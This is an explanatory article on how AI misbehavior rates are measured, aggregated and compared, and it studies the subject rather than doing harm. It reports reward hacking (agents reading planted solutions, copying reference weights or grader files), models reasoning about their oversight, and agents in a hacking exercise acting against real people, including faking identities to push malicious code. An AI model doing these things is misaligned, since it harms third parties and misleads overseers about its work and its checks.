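# Per-sample, per-scenario and any-of-k rates of AI misbehavior

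## What is counted when a model is tested for misbehavior

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Companies and government institutes test these models for misbehavior by putting them in situations where they could do something harmful or forbidden, such as explaining how to make a poison or deleting files without permission, and recording whether they do it. The published result is usually a percentage.

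A model can behave well on one run and badly on the next, so careful testers run each situation many times. The misbehavior rate they report may then be the share of all runs that went wrong, the share of situations in which at least one run went wrong, or the chance of at least one bad run in a given number of tries. The same test records can yield 2% by one of these measures and 87% by another, and the choice of measure can change which of two models has the higher rate.

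### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. A token with score z_i gets the probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

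*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next moves. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so about one run in fifty denies the request, even with the same prompt. The probability of denial is about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at a temperature of 2. If denying the request were the misbehavior under test, the operator could change its rate nearly a hundredfold without changing the model.

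Small differences between runs grow when the model is an agent, meaning that a program runs it in a loop so it can call tools, read the results and act again. One different token can lead to a different tool call and a different result, after which the two runs may have little in common. Hydari and Iqbal also list sources of variation other than token sampling, including live databases, changing web pages and timeouts.

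At temperature zero, a model always picks the top-scoring token, but its outputs still vary somewhat between runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. The result of a long sum on a computer depends slightly on the order of addition, which on a server depends partly on which requests are processed together. When two tokens nearly tie, that slight difference can change which one scores higher. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to small open models five times each at temperature zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B returned five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

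### Scenarios, samples and judges

A *scenario* is the fixed situation that testers give the model, either a prompt or an environment with a task in it. A *sample* is one run of the model on one scenario, whether a single reply or a whole agent run. Terms vary between groups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a scenario a "task" and a sample a "trial". The terms used for Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are more confusing, because UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* calls a scenario a "sample" and each repetition of it an "epoch".

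A test also needs a *judge* to decide whether a given sample counts as misbehavior. The judge can be a person, a rule written in code or another language model. According to Anthropic, code is fast and reproducible but misjudges variations its author did not foresee, people are the standard of quality but slow and expensive, and models are flexible but do not always give the same verdict on the same sample.

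A model's measured rate of misbehavior can depend heavily on how its answers are judged, as Larsen's experiment shows. He collected 20 answers to each prompt (five at each of four temperatures) from four models, and had a judge label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliances. The model's misbehavior rate on that prompt is 7 in 20 if only full compliance counts, and 18 in 20 if partial answers count too. Further sampling can't settle whether they should count.

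Two judges can also apply the same rubric differently. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. The Claude judge labeled fewer answers as refusals (79.3% against 83.1%), but its labels also varied between answers on fewer prompts (27.3% against 32%). With the Claude judge, the model therefore looked less safe by the share of samples but more consistent by the count of scenarios. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the Claude judge labeled them inconsistently on 9 of those prompts.

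### The table behind the percentages

Once a judge has ruled on every sample, the results fit in a table with one row per scenario and one column per sample. In the small invented example below, 1 marks misbehavior.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
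| Scenario 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *per-sample rate* ignores the rows and counts cells: 6 of 20, or 30%.

The *per-scenario rate* is the share of rows in which the scenario as a whole is judged to show misbehavior. One of several possible criteria is that a single bad sample is enough, and by that criterion the rate is 2 of 4, or 50%.

The *any-of-k rate* is the chance of at least one bad result in k tries. For k = 2, suppose somebody picks a scenario at random and tries it twice. In Scenario 3, a bad result is certain. In Scenario 2, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of samples include the bad one, so the chance is 40%. In the other two scenarios the chance is zero, so the average over all four is 35%.

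All three figures are correct summaries of the same twenty cells. Inspect can produce several of them from one set of records. By default, it averages the repetitions of each scenario (UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* describes this as the first of two steps) and then averages over scenarios. UK AISI also documents options that mark a scenario 1 if at least k repetitions succeeded, or that compute the probability of at least one success in k repetitions. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says the institute usually reports agent results as average pass rates, but warns that these "can flatten important nuances" when used alone.

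### Elicitation probability

Each cell of the table is a yes or a no, and each row has an underlying probability that one sample from that scenario shows the behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It is usually written p_i for scenario i. It depends on the scenario, the model and the model's settings, so changing the temperature can change it.

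Testers estimate p_i from the share of bad samples in a row, which approaches p_i as the row gets longer. Short rows are a poor guide to small probabilities. With ten samples, the observed share can only change in steps of 10%, and a scenario with p_i = 0.01 will produce no bad samples about 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with elicitation probabilities below 0.01 but above zero, including prompts that a tester who sampled only once would have judged harmless.

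Anyone who knew all the p_i could compute each of the three measures without running a single test. That makes it easy to see what the measures do, by inventing models whose probabilities are known exactly. Suppose that three models face the same 100 scenarios:

- Model A misbehaves with probability 0.02 in every scenario.
- Model B misbehaves every time in 2 scenarios and never in the other 98.
- Model C misbehaves with probability 0.1 in 10 scenarios and never in the other 90.

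| | Per-sample rate | Scenarios with at least one bad sample in 10 | Scenarios with at least one bad sample in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model C | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

These are expected values. For Model A, the probability that a scenario shows no misbehavior in ten samples is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 81.7%, so the probability of at least one misbehavior is 18.3%. For Model C, the same calculation gives 65.1% for each of the ten risky scenarios, which works out to 6.5% of all 100 scenarios. The two right-hand columns are per-scenario rates, but they are also the any-of-10 and any-of-100 rates for someone who picks one of the 100 scenarios at random and samples it 10 or 100 times.

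With ten samples for each of 100 scenarios, each model produces 1,000 samples. About 20 of Model A's samples are bad, spread over about 18 scenarios. Model B also produces 20 bad samples, but they are all the samples from just two scenarios. The per-sample rate is therefore about 2% for both models, even though Model A misbehaves in many more scenarios. With 100 samples per scenario, both per-sample rates are still 2%, but the share of scenarios with at least one bad sample is 43 times as high for Model A.

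Model C is safer than Model B by per-sample rate, which is half of Model B's, but worse by the number of scenarios with at least one bad sample. It has three times as many such scenarios as Model B with 10 samples per scenario, and five times as many with 100.

Real data show a similar pattern. Among the four models Larsen tested, Qwen 3 8B refused most often (92.5% of answers) and Google's Gemma 3 12B least often (78.5%). Yet Qwen 3 gave answers with differing labels on 27.7% of the prompts, and Gemma on only 18.4%. The parallel is loose, because a prompt that Gemma complied with all twenty times would have no differing labels and would count in Gemma's favor here. Still, a reader who saw only the refusal rates would have guessed wrong about which model was more predictable.

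Whether B or C is safer depends on who will use the model and how, which the table doesn't show. A customer who asks once and an attacker who is willing to ask a hundred times may face the same p_i but have very different chances of getting a harmful answer. A *threat model* states who or what could cause harm, by what means and with how many tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version for attacks on a model's safeguards, made up of a criterion for success, a distribution over the goals attackers might have, and the conditions under which they work, such as their resources and information.

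### Estimates and the quantities they estimate

Statisticians call the number a test produces an *estimate* and the quantity it is meant to approximate the *estimand*. An estimate can be wrong in several ways.

A test can miss misbehavior because it takes too few samples or because of which scenarios it includes. If only the 100 scenarios tested matter, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty to the finding that Model B misbehaves in two of them. But if they stand in for a much larger population of situations, and Model B misbehaves in 2% of those, a random list of 100 would miss all the bad ones about 13% of the time, and Model B would get a perfect score. For this reason, NIST, the US standards agency, estimates two separate quantities in its report AI 800-3 (2026). The trade news site ExecutiveGov explains that "benchmark accuracy" refers to a fixed set of questions and "generalized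 accuracy" to a broader population of similar ones.

The measured rate also depends on the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the true criterion it is supposed to apply, and write the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of bad samples the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless samples it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it errs in different directions, so one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

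The same judge error can also distort some measures much more than others. If a judge catches all of Model B's bad samples but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, each independently, the per-sample rate rises only from 2% to about 3%. With 100 samples per scenario, however, the share of scenarios with at least one flagged sample rises from 2% to about 64%, because nearly two thirds of the clean scenarios will have at least one false flag. The increase is smaller if the judge's mistakes cluster on a few scenarios. A high count of scenarios with at least one bad sample is therefore weak evidence until somebody has read the flagged samples.

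Better judges, longer rows and more scenarios all bring an estimate closer to its estimand, but they don't determine which estimand to choose. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. If a trial measured two-year survival under a new drug but three-year survival under the old one, nobody would accept the conclusion that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Likewise, a one-try rate for one model can't be compared with an any-of-100 rate for another. Even when testers apply the same measure to both models, they have to say why it is the right one. Every p_i of Models B and C is known exactly, yet the per-sample and per-scenario rates rank the two models in opposite orders.

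## The per-sample rate and the choice of unit

In the examples so far, every scenario had the same number of samples, so the per-sample rate was a plain average of the scenarios' observed shares. In general it is a weighted average. If scenario i has n_i samples, of which h_i are bad, then

per-sample rate = Σ h_i / Σ n_i = Σ w_i × (h_i / n_i), with w_i = n_i / Σ n_i.

Each h_i / n_i estimates p_i, so the rate estimates Σ w_i p_i, where w_i is scenario i's share of all samples. Testers can use other weights in the same formula, which will give a different rate from the same records.

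### Pooling samples or averaging scenarios

Suppose testers run an agent 90 times on an invoice-sorting task and see no misbehavior. They also run it 10 times on a task that requires freeing disk space, and in 5 of those runs it deletes files without permission. Pooling all 100 runs gives a misbehavior rate of 5%. Averaging the two tasks' rates, 0% and 50%, gives 25%. The results differ because pooling gives the disk task a weight of 0.1, while averaging gives it 0.5.

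The pooled rate depends on how many times the testers ran each task. If they ran the disk task another 90 times and half of those runs also went wrong, they would have 50 bad runs in 190. The pooled rate would rise to 26% although the agent hadn't changed, while the average over tasks would stay at 25%. However, the average is imprecise because half of its weight comes from ten runs in the original test. Five bad runs in ten are compatible with an elicitation probability anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% interval), so even if the agent never misbehaves with invoices, the true average could be anywhere from about 9% to 41%.

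The same gap appears in published data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen, which the paper calls metagaming. The pooled rate across 15 tests for scheming was 61.9%. But about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 samples came from one test, on sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 96.5%. The rate was below 20% in 12 of the other 14 tests. If each test is given the same weight, the average is about 18%.

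Williams and colleagues compare the pooled figure with a rate of 0.12% in ordinary ChatGPT use and conclude that metagaming was more than 500 times as common in the tests. If each test counted equally, the ratio would be about 150. Their point that the tests provoke far more metagaming holds either way, but much of the factor of 500 comes from the size of one test.

### From a rate to a number of incidents

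Of the three measures, only the per-sample rate can be multiplied by the number of samples in real use to give the expected number of incidents. This works even if incidents cluster, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. The result is only an average, and the chance of seeing at least one incident needs a separate calculation.

Each weight w_i must also match the share of real traffic that falls in scenario i. Model C from the previous section misbehaves with probability 0.1 in 10 of its 100 scenarios and never in the rest, so its per-sample rate in an evenly weighted test is 1%. If real traffic is spread just as evenly, a million requests include 100,000 risky ones and lead to about 10,000 incidents. If the ten risky scenarios make up only 0.1% of traffic, a million requests to the same model, with the same test score, include 1,000 risky ones and lead to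 about 100 incidents.

Model A, which misbehaves with probability 0.02 in every scenario, would cause about 20,000 incidents per million requests however traffic is distributed across scenarios. Weights matter only because elicitation probabilities differ between scenarios. They can also change which model is worse. Model B has twice Model C's per-sample rate, but it causes no incidents if users never bring up the two scenarios in which it fails.

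Testers who write their own scenarios rarely know how common each one is in practice. They can avoid this problem by drawing scenarios at random from real use instead. Each kind of situation then appears about as often as it does in practice, so the share of bad samples needs no reweighting.

### Rates measured on real traffic

Williams and colleagues measured misbehavior in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 between March 12 and 26, 2026. A GPT-5 model checked the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and they reported the rates per 100,000 responses. The most common problem was presenting something as true when GPT-5.4's reasoning indicated that it was not, at 322 per 100,000, or about one response in 310. Unsafe help with self-harm was among the rarest, at 3.7 per 100,000, or about one response in 27,000.

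OpenAI also tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. For GPT-5.4, the two kinds of rate look like this:

| Category | Real traffic, per 100,000 turns | Challenging Prompts | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 61 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 331 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | 146 |
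| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 351 |

Multiplying the 21.0% failure rate for harassment on the hard prompts by a million turns gives 210,000 harassing responses, but the traffic rate implies 634. No single correction factor would fix this, because the ratio of the hard-prompt rate to the traffic rate ranges from 0 to more than 1,200 across categories. The ranking of categories also differs, with failures involving violence more common than those involving sexual content on the hard prompts, but only one-eighth as common in traffic. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt on non-violent wrongdoing but misbehaved in that way about 11 times per 100,000 turns with real users.

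The hard prompts do not reliably show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 turns in traffic but rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the hard prompts. Across three successive releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which a category's traffic rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate on the hard prompts moved in the same direction in 7 of them. This count somewhat understates the hard prompts' reliability, because three of the other six cases were ties in the extremism category, where every model scored 0.0%. The hard prompts are also mainly meant to show how a model behaves in dangerous situations that random traffic would seldom include.

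A traffic rate also applies only to the traffic sampled. This sample excluded business accounts, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the programming interface (API) that developers use. Traffic also changes over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions in the meantime may explain part of this.

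If the judge wrongly flagged just one harmless response in 27,000, those errors alone would produce the whole self-harm figure.

A model has no traffic before its release, so Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove the last response and have the new model write another. They call this deployment simulation. It got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases above. Some of its estimates for GPT-5.4 were far off, but others were close, and the estimate of 15.9 per 100,000 for violent wrongdoing matched the later measurement exactly.

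The worst estimate was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool for arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation estimated 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, and changes in what users asked mattered less. Weighting the scenarios correctly is therefore not enough if they aren't faithful copies. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

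Outside researchers can't see a company's traffic, so they have to get their weights from another source. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had five OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations. In 95% of cases, the resulting rate was within a factor of about 11 of the rate on OpenAI's own traffic. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but too rough for counting incidents. For the kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few conversations involving agents, and 3% of the sample contained only a greeting, which counts toward the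 denominator but hardly ever leads to misbehavior.

### Messages, actions, runs and users

All these traffic rates count single responses. A tester could instead count conversations, users, an agent's actions or its complete runs, and the percentage would change with the unit.

If 0.32% of responses are bad and every conversation has ten responses, the share of conversations with at least one bad response can be anywhere from 0.32% to 3.2%. It is lowest if the bad responses fill a few conversations completely, and highest if no conversation contains more than one. If each user receives 100 responses, the share of users who get at least one bad response can be anywhere from 0.32% to 32%. The rate per response doesn't determine the actual share within these ranges, so a tester who wants a rate per user has to record which user received each response.

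A security incident in July 2026 shows how much the unit matters for agents. UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a hacking exercise in which agents running on seven models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agents had access to the open internet, and the filters that normally block dangerous hacking were switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, and UK AISI counted 19 such actions in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

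| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5. The share of runs estimates how likely an agent is to overstep its task, which is what somebody about to start one wants to know. Actions per run measures the amount of such conduct. It isn't a percentage, because it would rise above 1 if agents typically took several unsanctioned actions per run. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides what the agent did, since creating several fake identities for one purpose could be one action or several. UK AISI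 warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

A third possibility is the share of all actions that were unsanctioned. An agent can take hundreds of actions in a run, nearly all of them harmless. If each run had 200 actions, the 19 unsanctioned ones would be less than 0.1% of the total. That figure would help someone designing a monitor that checks every action, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it for the risk that a run will include an unsanctioned action.

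The 8.2% in the bottom row is a pooled rate over 122 runs, and Mythos 5 has a weight of 43/122 because the institute happened to run it 43 times. Weighting the seven models equally gives 3.4%. Neither number describes any particular model, so the single-model rows are more informative.

Even the 20.9% for Mythos 5 is not a clean estimate of one elicitation probability, because its 43 runs differed in setup and influenced one another. The institute used two different simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent repetitions of a single scenario, nine bad runs would be compatible with a probability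 between about 11% and 35%.

The zeros in the table also don't rule out misbehavior by the five other models, which had only 44 runs between them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found this particularly pronounced in Mythos 5, but got similar results with models from other companies.

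Mythos 5 had a much higher rate in replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the record of a run, and that it began the attack in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% doesn't contradict the 20.9%, because each replay starts in a situation that Anthropic chose and is therefore a sample from a different scenario. The chance that a fresh run leads to this attack by this route is the replay rate multiplied by the chance that a fresh run gets to that point.

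The denominator can be even harder to choose than the unit. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, which gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. With four incidents and the larger denominator, the rate is about one per 120 million transcripts.

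The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because the wider search included a vast number of transcripts from other kinds of tests and from training. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but had been given it by mistake. To estimate how often Claude breaks into real systems under those conditions, one would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs that met them. The 481 million transcripts also include logs of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task, so a single run may add several transcripts to the denominator.

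## How an average hides misbehavior concentrated in a few scenarios

Even with the right unit, denominator and weights, a per-sample rate doesn't show which scenarios a model misbehaves in. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 scenarios and both have a rate of 2%. Model A misbehaves occasionally in all 100, while Model B always misbehaves in two and never in the rest. Model B's developer could bring the rate to zero by finding and blocking those two scenarios, but Model A's developer couldn't do the same because its misbehavior is spread across all of them.

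The two models differ in *heterogeneity*, how much the elicitation probability p_i varies across scenarios. Model A has none, and Model B has the maximum possible for an average of 2%.

### Splitting the variance

Write 1 for a bad sample and 0 for a good one, and suppose somebody picks a scenario at random and samples it once. The chance of a 1 is m, the mean of the p_i, and the variance of the result is m(1 − m). This variance has two parts:

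m(1 − m) = mean of p_i(1 − p_i) + Var(p_i)

The mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance within scenarios, the randomness that remains once the scenario is known. It is zero if, in each scenario, the model either always misbehaves or never does. Var(p_i) is the variance between scenarios. The two add up to m(1 − m) because the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) equals m minus the mean of p_i², and the mean of p_i² equals m² + Var(p_i).

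The *intraclass correlation* is the between-scenario part as a share of the total, Var(p_i) / [m(1 − m)].

| | Mean m | Variance within scenarios | Variance between scenarios | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0196 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

Model C misbehaves with probability 0.1 in 10 of its 100 scenarios, so the mean of p_i² is 0.001. Subtracting m², or 0.0001, leaves a between-scenario variance of 0.0009, which is about 9% of the total variance of 0.0099.

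The intraclass correlation, ρ, is so named because it is the correlation between two samples of the same scenario. After one bad sample, the chance that another sample of the same scenario is also bad is m + ρ(1 − m). That is 2% for Model A, 100% for Model B and 10% for Model C. Model C's 10% is ten times its average rate, which matters for the any-of-k rate.

Misbehavior can be concentrated in a few scenarios even when the intraclass correlation is low. For example, if a model misbehaves with probability 0.02 in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, its intraclass correlation is only about 0.02. The correlation reaches 1 only if, in each scenario, the model either always misbehaves or never does.

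The intraclass correlation, ρ, also determines how much repeated samples improve the estimate of a model's average. If testers draw N scenarios at random from a large population and sample each n times, they estimate the population's average about as precisely as they would with Nn / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] scenarios sampled once each. For 100 scenarios with ten samples each, the equivalent number of scenarios is 1,000 for Model A, about 550 for Model C and 100 for Model B, whose repeated samples add no precision.

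### What a single sample per scenario can't show

If a tester wants only the average, the most efficient design is therefore to use many scenarios and sample each one once. But the results then can't show how much the rate of misbehavior varies between scenarios.

Suppose testers draw 100 scenarios from a large population in which Models A and B misbehave in the same patterns as before, and take one sample per scenario from each model. Each newly drawn scenario then has a 2% chance of producing a bad sample, whichever model they test. Each model has a 13% chance of producing no bad samples, a 27% chance of producing one and a 27% chance of producing two, and the two models' chances are also equal for every other count. No statistical method can therefore use such data to tell the models apart.

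If the testers use a fixed list of 100 scenarios instead, Model B gives exactly two bad samples on every pass through the list, while Model A's count varies. But they need to run the list twice, taking two samples per scenario, to notice the difference.

Two samples per scenario are enough to expose Model B, which will misbehave both times in two scenarios. Model A has about a 4% chance of misbehaving both times in at least one of the 100 scenarios. Model C takes more samples to expose. With ten per scenario, it averages 2.6 scenarios with at least two bad samples, compared with 0.4 for a model that misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere.

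Several recent tests of *reward hacking* (cheating a task's scoring instead of doing the task) have this limitation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave agents 89 programming and command-line tasks, each with an extra folder containing the reference solution and the scoring tests. Software logged every access to these files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether an agent had cheated. Each of five models did each task once under each of five prompts.

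When the prompt warned in general terms against exploiting vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 14 of the 88 runs that finished, or 15.9%. The model may have had a 16% chance of opening them on every task, or it may always open them on those 14 tasks and never on the others. Running each task only once can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Single runs can still show differences between groups of scenarios. Roth and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long the models took to solve them honestly and found more cheating on the slower ones, which suggests that the elicitation probabilities differ between tasks. How much they vary among tasks of similar difficulty remains unknown.

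The prompt is also part of the scenario, and the rates differed greatly between prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs with no warning and in none when instructed to leave solution and test files alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs with no warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and still 16.3% when expressly forbidden to read the folder. Across all models and prompts, the files were opened in 16.4% of 2,183 runs, an average of 25 rates that range from 0% to 59.8%.

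It is debatable whether some of the runs without a warning count as cheating. The note that Roth and colleagues placed in the folder describes the contents but doesn't forbid opening them. In one such run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

### METR's reward-hacking rates

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, reported a more extreme case in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, June 2025). An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning engineering tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites it as 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

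A pooled rate for both sets would depend mostly on how many runs came from each, and it wouldn't help anyone predict what o3 does on a given task.

In the task on which o3 always cheated, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data). A scoring program measures the script's running time and checks that the trained model's weights, its internal numbers, are close to those of a reference copy. An agent can cheat by copying the reference weights instead of training the model.

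*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week project from a BlueDot course, ran o3 on this task ten times, and a language-model judge marked all ten runs as cheating. That result is compatible with a probability of cheating per run as low as 69%, but not with one near the 30% average for RE-Bench.

The project also tried other prompts. Adding a sentence that forbade copying the reference model made no difference, and neither did a long rewrite with detailed instructions. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the count from ten in ten to three in ten. When the prompt presented the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. The samples are small and the author had checked the judge on only a few examples, but chance would not easily produce a drop as large as the one after the warning. So even a 100% rate can be limited to particular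 wordings of one task.

The features of this task suggest why agents might cheat so much more on RE-Bench than on HCAST. The agent knows exactly how the scoring program works and can run it as often as it likes, and the shortcut takes far less effort than an honest solution. We can't tell from METR's two rates how much each feature contributes, because the two sets of tasks differ in many ways.

HCAST and RE-Bench may also differ in how easily testers can detect cheating. According to the replication, METR's methods included looking for abnormally high scores and using language-model judges and classifiers. A search for abnormal scores can catch an agent that cuts a script's running time to almost nothing. It is less useful on a pass-or-fail task, where an agent that cheats gets the same score as one that passes honestly. It may also miss failed attempts to cheat. If METR missed a larger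 share of the cheating on HCAST than on RE-Bench, the true ratio is below 43.

### Harder versions of the same tasks

One way to separate possible causes is to change only one feature of a task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this by varying difficulty. It tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step work such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In one log-searching task, an honest solution took about eight steps, but o3 finished in two by copying the answers from a file meant for the grader.

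Each step had a standard and a hard version. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but offered the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls in the standard versions and 23 in the hard ones.

| | Standard versions | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
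| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. Models with low rates on the standard versions often had the largest relative increases. DeepSeek-V3's rate, for example, rose more than sixfold. Two Claude models rose from 0%, but Thaman cautions that neither increase is statistically significant by itself. The 0% results are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%, so they don't show that a model never cheats on standard tasks.

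He also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the finding that no model's rate fell. That calculation treats the 13 models as independent, but they all faced the same hard tasks. If a few of those tasks were unusually tempting to cheat on, every model's rate would rise. The finding is therefore strong evidence about these tasks but weaker evidence about hard tasks in general. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, by Roth and colleagues, did find a similar pattern in text games. Most models cheated more when they had fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

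Thaman's tasks also form chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps need the results of earlier ones. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. Step five is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent. Thaman attributes the jump to the agent no longer being able to check its own work, although longer chains differ in other ways too. A test of only short chains would have produced a low average and missed the jump.

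The rate varied less between kinds of work. For o3, it ranged from 7.5% for data processing to 14.5% for speeding up programs. The lowest rates by kind of work aren't informative. For example, Thaman gives 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data processing, but a single incident would put the rate above 1% with ten instances of six steps, and even if all 35 of the model's chains were data processing.

### Where the average stands among the scenarios

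In the text-game study, an agent could cheat in four ways: reading a file with the solution, exploiting a bug in the game's code, reading an opponent's instructions, or adding text to what the opponent sees. The bugs included a Sudoku board that accepts zeros and a Tower of Hanoi that lets players put a large disk on a smaller one. Each run consisted of three consecutive games. The rates below are shares of runs, and the average weights the four kinds of cheating equally.

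| | Reading the solution | Exploiting a bug | Reading opponent's instructions | Adding text for opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

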